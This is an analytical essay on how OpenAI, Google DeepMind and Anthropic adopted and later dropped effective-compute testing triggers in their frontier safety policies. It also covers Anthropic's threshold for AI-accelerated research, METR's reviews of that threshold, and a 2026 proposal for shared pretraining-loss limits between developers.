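After Anthropic adopted its fourfold rule, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote effective compute into their safety policies. OpenAI chose a twofold interval in December 2023, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold one in May 2024. Both had dropped the measure by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did.

### OpenAI's doubling rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought its rating down to medium, and would stop developing one that stayed at critical. The company promised to test models often enough to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

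OpenAI did not define effective compute. It named no reference method, performance measure or baseline model, and it is not clear whether better methods counted towards the doubling. If they did, a major algorithmic breakthrough would already raise effective compute, and OpenAI would have had little reason to list it separately unless it meant breakthroughs in prompting or fine-tuning. Outsiders had to interpret the term themselves. One summary, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, described the trigger as a twofold increase in "effective training compute", although OpenAI's sentence does not contain the word "training". In its own short version, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised tests at every doubling "during training runs".

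Taken literally, the rule was demanding. If a 90-day training run at constant speed ends at ten times the effective compute of the last tested model, and effective compute grows in step with the operations performed, tests fall due on days 18, 36 and 72. Anthropic later allowed about a month for a full round of tests. At that pace, OpenAI would still have been working on the first round when the second fell due, so it would have needed much quicker tests to keep to the interval. OpenAI had also promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, which takes extra time.

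OpenAI set no safety buffer and relied on forecasts to give it time to act. For example, it would strengthen security once it expected a model to reach the high level, without waiting for a test to confirm it. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and calculate that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. OpenAI then halts training until it has adequate safeguards. Such a forecast can account for improvements that leave effective compute unchanged, but it requires knowing how dangerous abilities grow with scale, which Anthropic had been unable to establish for its buffer.

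The beta policy had no fixed deadline for tests. The closest equivalent was a monthly risk report to the company's leadership and board, and managers could change its frequency.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an effective-compute figure for any model, or a record of tests at successive doublings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed the doubling rule. It later removed the low and medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Some of the beta's wording had therefore not guided what the company did, though this is only weak evidence about the doubling rule.

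### Testing before release

The doubling rule is missing from the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, if OpenAI has not already dealt with the resulting risks. OpenAI gave four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, including major agents used only inside the company
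- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it or releasing its weights
- a minor update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in ability

OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. If a score reaches a preset level, the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether it has, or asks for deeper study such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. In doubtful cases, the group also decides whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI tests a model during training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

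OpenAI's reason for relying on automated tests also counts against a compute trigger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A developer that waited for effective compute to double could miss such improvements, at least if it measured effective compute by pretraining loss. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for dropping the doubling rule.

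The new scope covers post-training, which the old multiple may have missed. The new version is weaker during training, because it makes testing depend on OpenAI's forecasts, while the beta required tests at each doubling. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, describes the new structure as more sensible but the document as a whole as not much of a commitment.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with the law in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". This refers to the fixed levels of raw compute in legislation, so it does not explain why OpenAI gave up a ratio in effective compute. OpenAI now uses legal compute thresholds to set the scope of its public obligations, and its own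 judgment of plausible danger to set the scope of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI soon had to apply the new approach to a serious case. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, from several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of the company's models to do so. Testing had therefore found the danger before release, but a critical model can also do harm during development, and a test timed for release may come too late to prevent that.

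OpenAI may change its rules again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was preparing a new version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised its precautions by stage: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

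### Google DeepMind's sixfold aim

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk without further safeguards. One such level was the ability to help an amateur carry out a severe cyberattack. The company aimed to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

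Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind defined effective compute, describing it in a footnote as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute in one metric. It did not explain how these combine, which matters because model size and dataset size already determine most of the compute. It also did not name a test text or baseline model. It gave a rough conversion: a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure matches the common practice of enlarging a model and its training text by the same factor, because 2.45 times the parameters and 2.45 times the text take six times the compute.

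"Three months of fine-tuning progress" is also ambiguous. It could mean three calendar months since the last test, or as much improvement as three months of fine-tuning usually brings. On the second reading, the company would have needed a measure of post-training gains. Anthropic said five months later that it did not have one.

Google DeepMind's safety buffer was the same size as the interval between its tests. The company planned to design tests that it was confident would set off an alarm before a model came within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. By the formula used earlier for Anthropic's policy, the worst-case margin is 6 ÷ 6 = 1, compared with 1.5 for Anthropic. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm in one test could reach the critical level by the time the next test was due, leaving no time to run it.

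Compute growth and fine-tuning together could use up more than the whole buffer. A model could reach 5.9 times the effective compute and gain almost three months of fine-tuning before either condition required a test. Anthropic informally estimates that post-training adds a factor of three a year, or about 1.3 over three months. If the two gains multiply, the model would end up at about 1.3 times the critical level. A larger buffer would have prevented this, and the policy's wording allowed for a larger one. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the policy, describes the buffer as "at least" sixfold.

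Google DeepMind may never have used the sixfold interval to set the date of a test. It intended to put the framework into practice by early 2025, but on 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0, which had no multiple of effective compute.

### From a number to a "material" change

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities". It still refers to a safety buffer but no longer gives its size, and says the company might test more often if progress makes the buffer too small. Footnotes give reasons for dropping autonomy as a risk category and for changing the release process, but not for removing the sixfold interval.

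Later versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tied the tests to events. Under version 3.0 (September 2025), the company assesses the risk of each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions of the model if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the procedure in more detail. After a post-training run, staff compare the model's origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that went through a full assessment. If the model is materially better, they ask whether the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk, and they may run a light version of the danger tests. The model needs a new full assessment only if the answer is yes. *Google raises security to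 level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that version 3.1 was still the latest.

Google DeepMind's procedure resembles Anthropic's 2024 preliminary assessment, but without the factor of four. Both compare a new model with the last fully assessed one, though Google DeepMind's also covers post-training. The company has not said how large an increase must be to count as "material", so an outsider with all the benchmark scores still could not tell whether it had skipped a required assessment.

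Google DeepMind's warning distance has also become vaguer. In 2024, the warning had to come while a model was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a critical level. In 2026, the company describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies of this kind. Naver, a South Korean internet company, came closest to the effective-compute rules. In its 2024 framework, it planned to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. A sixfold rise in performance has no clear meaning, but Naver suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator, which would make its rule similar to Google DeepMind's.

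Microsoft and Amazon set no effective-compute multiple in the policies they published in 2025. Microsoft screens models for warning signs during pretraining, after pretraining, and before release. Amazon tests models during training, before release, and before major updates to released models.

### Two, four and six

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 2x | 4x | 6x |
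| Definition of effective compute | None | Compute needed without better training techniques | Performance measure based on scaling laws |
| Time condition | None for tests; monthly risk reports | Three months, later six | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Baseline | Not stated | Last tested model | Not stated |
| Safety buffer | None stated | 6x, dropped in 2024 | At least 6x |
| Strength of wording | Tests "would include" each doubling | Commitment | Aim |
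| Current status | Absent since April 2025 | Absent since February 2026 | Absent since February 2025 |

If all three companies had measured effective compute in the same way, their multiples would lead to different testing schedules. At the elevenfold yearly growth used earlier, OpenAI would have to test about every three and a half months, Anthropic every seven and Google DeepMind every nine.

The companies may not have measured effective compute in the same way, and the differences in measurement could be large enough to cancel out the differences between their triggers. The improvement in the earlier worked example is worth four times the compute if the scaling exponent is 0.05, but only twice if it is 0.10 and about six times if it is 0.039. Published exponents differ by at least this much, so a twofold rise on one company's curve could be the same improvement as a fourfold rise on another's.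 Nothing published suggests that the companies chose their triggers to allow for this, and OpenAI did not name a measure.

The multiples also don't show how much risk each company would tolerate. A long interval can be safe if the tests give warning early enough, while poor tests can make even a short interval unsafe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind aimed for a similar buffer, so Google DeepMind's longer interval left less room for error on paper. OpenAI set no buffer, so no similar calculation is possible for it. It may have chosen a short interval because it was more cautious or because it had lighter tests in mind.

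### Why the retreat is hard to interpret

All three companies that had written effective compute into their policies have removed it. Two of them never published a measurement or gave a reason for the removal, and Google DeepMind may never have used its rule. The removals therefore don't establish that the calculation failed at either of those two companies.

The decisions were not independent either. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in its first framework and thanked METR, which had also advised Anthropic. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its new capability reports paralleled Anthropic's. Companies that took up an idea from one another could also follow one another in dropping it.

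Two explanations fit the timing. The first is that the shift towards post-training from late 2024 had made the measure less useful, and OpenAI's remarks about reasoning support this. The second is that companies prefer rules that leave them more discretion. Rules that use "regularly" and "material" are harder to breach than one that says "every 6x", so a company might choose them even if the multiple worked well. The published policies are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributed.

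Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind replaced the effective-compute multiple with another number, although both were better placed than a regulator to measure one. Both chose instead to test mainly when they release a new model. Outsiders can see when that happens, which was never true of a doubling in effective compute. However, a release trigger does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

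## Why the 2026 policy no longer uses the trigger

Anthropic kept its effective-compute trigger longer than the other two companies. It removed the trigger on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the whole Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither the new policy nor its announcement gives a reason for removing the trigger. In version 3.0, the words "effective compute" appear only in a changelog entry about the 2024 revision.

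From 2024, Anthropic also used the growth rate of effective compute to define one of its danger thresholds, the one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It has reworded that threshold several times, and in November 2026 it declared that it had met the latest version.

### Reports on a schedule

Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has released, plus any internal models that could pose significant further risk. For each model, the report gives test results, describes the safeguards, and assesses whether the benefits justify the risks. The schedule depends only on the time elapsed, much like the time limit in the older versions.

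A second rule covers models that appear between reports. When Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any in the latest risk report, it publishes a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. For an internal model within the report's scope, it has 30 days from that determination to publish the discussion.

The wording resembles "notably more capable" in the 2024 policy, which Anthropic had defined as a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training gains. Version 3.0 has no such definition, so Anthropic judges for itself whether a model qualifies. The old conditions required Anthropic to run a full round of danger tests, while the new one requires it to publish an analysis. The new duties begin only when a model is in use, inside or outside the company, whereas the 2023 policy required tests during training.

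Anthropic revised the policy four times in the following months:

| Version | Effective date (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Complete rewrite, without the effective-compute trigger |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New rules for analyses between reports; new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
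| 3.4 | 8 July | Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; research threshold revised again |

Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

By version 3.4, the baseline for "significantly more capable" had changed. Anthropic now compares a new release with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. A developer still cannot avoid the rule by releasing a series of small improvements, because a model without a published analysis does not count towards the baseline. But a brief analysis in a system card is enough for a model to count, and Anthropic aims to hold its risk reports to a higher standard than its system cards.

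The 30-day allowance also extends the maximum wait for a full report. If Anthropic releases a model the day after one report's cut-off date, publishes that report 30 days later and publishes the next one six months after that, the model first appears in a risk report about seven months after release. Only the "significantly more capable" rule would require an earlier analysis.

For internal models, version 3.4 requires an analysis only if the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models already analysed. This covers some models that a rule tied to public release would not cover. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model meets this condition, and outsiders cannot see when that happens.

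### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a combination of problems, including capability thresholds that had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

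The other problems were outside the company. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favour competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards Anthropic had sketched for more dangerous models. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". It also argued that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on.

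None of these reasons involves effective compute, the fourfold interval or the six-month clock. Anthropic described ambiguity about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, not about when to test it. The announcement is therefore no evidence that the company judged the measure a failure.

The structure of the new policy suggests a possible explanation, though Anthropic has not offered it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the first policy's promise to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. To keep that promise, Anthropic needed a warning early enough to stop a training run. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Without a general promise to pause, Anthropic has less need for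 a warning in the middle of training.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In April it added that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances. These provisions depend on competitors' positions and the company's discretion, and neither requires regular measurement during training.

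### Effective compute as a danger threshold

Anthropic's second use of effective compute concerned the speed of progress. If AI systems did much of AI research, their abilities might improve faster than anyone could test them or prepare safeguards. Version 2.0 therefore included a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

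The yardstick was the historical growth rate described earlier, about 35-fold a year. Because growth compounds, doubling its speed means squaring the yearly multiple, which puts the threshold at about 1,200-fold a year and magnifies any error in the estimate. Anthropic had informally assumed that post-training contributed a factor of three a year. If the true factor was two, the threshold falls to about 550-fold, and if it was four, it rises to about 2,200-fold.

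The lower level caused difficulties first. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0 defined the higher threshold without using effective compute. A model would reach it if Anthropic determined that the model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The policy no longer included a yearly multiple or a way to measure progress.

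Readers noticed that this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of improvement. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

The April version also set out two ways to meet the threshold. The first was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was met if Anthropic "observe[d] or expect[ed]" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if it was plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounted for much of the doubling.

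A footnote explained the doubling with an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, the "effective scaleup" would be ninefold, and double the rate would mean roughly 81-fold. The example uses the arithmetic of effective compute only to illustrate what "double" means, not to set a limit, and it leaves out post-training. Someone who took 81-fold as the limit but counted growth the 2024 way, with a baseline of 35-fold, would declare a doubling when progress was only about 1.24 times as fast as before.

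Another problem with the April wording was that it compared actual progress with progress in an imagined world without AI's help, so the threshold could be met while progress was slowing down. In a hypothetical case, the best models once improved by 10 points a year on some scale and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without AI's help. AI has doubled the rate from what it would have been, but progress is no faster than it used to be.

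In July Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because AI's contribution might continue only to offset a slowdown from other causes. Version 3.4 therefore requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without it, over at least three generations of models. In the example, the second condition requires 20 points a year. Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could.

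Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision made part of it easier to apply, because anyone with the data can measure a past rate of progress. But the definition still includes a hypothetical rate of progress without AI, which nobody can observe.

### The slope of an index

A company needs a measure of overall ability to apply any of these wordings, but the policy does not name one. In practice, much of the evidence has come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope of a line fitted to leading models' scores by date gives the rate of progress in points per year. The ratio of a recent slope to an earlier one shows how much progress has accelerated.

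The slope is related to effective compute, but Ho and colleagues found that the same number of points corresponds to quite different multiples of effective compute in different families of models. If the multiple were always the same, doubling the slope would square the yearly multiple, as in the step from 9-fold to 81-fold. The developer can compare a slope with an earlier one without converting either into compute, so it needs no baseline training runs.

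The first risk report under the new policy relied on weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In an updated review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

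According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to examine its pace of progress. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

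Using the ninefold annual baseline in Anthropic's footnote, a slope ratio of 1.9 would correspond to growth of about 65-fold a year, a little short of the 81-fold needed for a doubling of the pace. The ends of the interval would correspond to about 27-fold and 470-fold. Measured progress had clearly accelerated, but it was unclear from the data whether its pace had doubled.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that the index overstates its acceleration. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors, and the comparison with other developers would then understate the acceleration.

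The slope also cannot show why progress accelerated, although the threshold requires automation to be a plausible cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this guess very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed the new research threshold first among the changes to the policy since the previous report. In the public version, Anthropic concluded that AI was accelerating its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.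 METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

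A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of two, and METR's interval for the index runs from 25% below two to 40% above it. On these figures, measurement alone could not show whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's fourfold trigger had the same weakness, because reasonable fits to the same losses could give values above or below four.

Two readers who had not taken part in METR's assessment reached firmer conclusions. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and she wrote in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a roughly twofold speed-up had "obviously" been happening.

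On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on the pace of its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes.

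Expectation matters because a slope can be measured only from the scores of several finished models, and the research behind those models is over by the time the scores are available. Earlier versions of the filing first warned that Anthropic might recognise an acceleration only after it had occurred, and later said that this had already happened. Waiting for proof of a doubling from the index would therefore have delayed any response.

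Acting on a forecast makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner points out that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. The filing does not identify the models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects. Still, Anthropic used its discretion to declare a threshold met when it could probably have defended the opposite conclusion, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that companies use vague rules only to escape their duties.

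Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the research threshold. But a doubled pace of progress describes a company over a period of time, not a particular model, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on models it has not yet released. The policy does not explain which model would then require the review. In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications.

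### The index and effective compute compared

An index could also serve the older purpose of showing when one model has improved enough over another to need testing. The table compares the two measures on the six tests from the first section.

| Test | Effective compute | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in advance | Needs a reference method, a test text and a fitted curve | Needs a list of benchmarks and a fitting method |
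| Available in time | Can be estimated during pretraining | A score needs a model that can take the benchmarks; a slope needs several models |
| Reproducible by outsiders | Needs the private text and baseline runs | Possible for released models on public benchmarks |
| Hard to game | Depends on the choice of text and fit | Depends on the choice of benchmarks and on training aimed at them |
| Tracks dangerous ability | Misses post-training if based on pretraining loss | Includes post-training, but averages over many skills |
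| Leads to a definite duty | Full danger tests at fourfold, until 2026 | None attached to a score |

The index does best on the fifth test because it measures the model as people will use it. Better reinforcement learning or tools can raise the score, whereas the 2024 definition of effective compute did not count them. But the index measures general ability, and a model could become much better at designing viruses without much change in its average across dozens of benchmarks. Developers can therefore use an index to decide when to run tests for dangerous capabilities, but not as a substitute for those tests.

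Outsiders can also check an index more easily, at least for released models. Ho and colleagues built theirs from published scores, without access to any company's training runs. They could not have done this for an internal model, and METR needed Anthropic's internal data for its analysis. The result also depends heavily on which models an analyst includes, as the gap between METR's ratios of 1.9 and 1.4 shows.

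Effective compute is more useful than an index when early warning matters most. A developer can track pretraining loss during a run, whereas an index score can understate the capabilities of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. An index would therefore suit a rule that requires testing before release or internal use better than a rule meant to stop a training run in time.

As for the last test, version 3.4 doesn't state how many points make a model "significantly more capable", but Anthropic could attach a duty to the index by adding that number. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a limit of seven points above the last fully analysed model would require a new analysis about every six months, and more often if progress accelerated.

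## Pretraining loss as a shared limit between developers

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that they not cross a limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's 2023 policy had named the same quantity, cross-entropy loss on a test set, as a way to track effective compute, but Anthropic wanted it for deciding when to test a model, not when to stop. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss figures and three objections.

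### A ceiling set in loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay, which describes an industry standard for training. The standard would set a first limit, using a measure every developer can track, and name a concrete achievement required before anyone crosses it. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would be set in the same way. Several OpenAI employees added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

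A shared ceiling on pretraining loss avoids the hardest step in Anthropic's old trigger, the conversion from loss to compute. Developers would not need a baseline curve or an exponent, and a 1% error in the loss would not become a larger error in compute. But Anthropic only had to compare its own models on its own test text, while a shared ceiling requires loss figures that are comparable between companies.

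Pachocki argues for a limit on loss because tests for particular dangers can miss others. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but admits that he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. Loss reflects general ability, so a limit on it could apply before anyone has identified the danger. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, reports that he also argues that loss, unlike benchmarks, has no maximum score for models to reach, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

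The drawback is that nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki acknowledges this problem in his essay. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he names: comparing companies, the gap between loss and any test a developer could act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor below which loss cannot fall.

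### The two loss curves

OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, say that test text resembling the training data would let a model score well by memorising, and that private code is the best test text they have found. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732.

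*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, OpenAI would take about a year and a half to go from 0.732 to 0.70. At the later pace, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Developers who wanted a limit in place before loss reached that range would therefore have to agree on it very soon.

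Anthropic's curve, measured on the company's own code, has a similar shape. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By April 2026 the best model was at 0.250, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic has released, is at 0.237. Anthropic also had an internal model at 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2, and another at 0.225 in November. A ceiling that applied only to released models would have taken effect after the company had reached it internally.

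These figures allow a rough check of a 2024 finding that outsiders could not test at the time. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less than four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus, but did not give the ratio. With the formula from the section on measurement, an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the fall in loss from 0.295 to 0.279 gives a ratio of about 3.1. A floor of 0.05 raises it to 3.9, and an exponent of 0.04 with no floor gives 4.0. If Anthropic measured loss on similar text at the time, the finding was plausible, but the ratio may have been close to four.

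Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so OpenAI's progress in that period, when most developers' policies took shape, came almost entirely from post-training. Early in that shift, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining could become less effective as companies turned to reasoning methods. He also cited growing evidence that pretraining was "hitting a wall", which the 2026 figures contradict. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures as confirmation that pretraining had continued to improve with less public attention. A trigger that measured only loss would hardly have gone off while reasoning models were arriving, but would have gone off repeatedly in 2026.

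### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. He compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, where higher is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
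| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses can be compared only within each company. The index scores are not quite comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

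Across the three Sonnet models, the index rose by 10.5 points while the pretraining loss stayed the same. A trigger based on pretraining would have treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as having the same effective compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and would not have required a new test. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results came close to several danger thresholds and led Anthropic to prepare stronger safeguards for its successor.

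The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is a stronger argument against a ceiling, because loss ranks the two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Under the same formula and exponent as before, GPT-4.5 would count as having about 1.8 times the effective compute of o3.

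A model's loss still helps predict its ability. In the last four rows of the table, every fall in loss comes with a higher score. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the loss of its pretrained version. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress among the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

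If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a cap has left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then put more effort into those, which would make progress faster than he estimates. But in the chess experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning brought larger gains to models with more pretraining, so a cap might also slow post-training somewhat.

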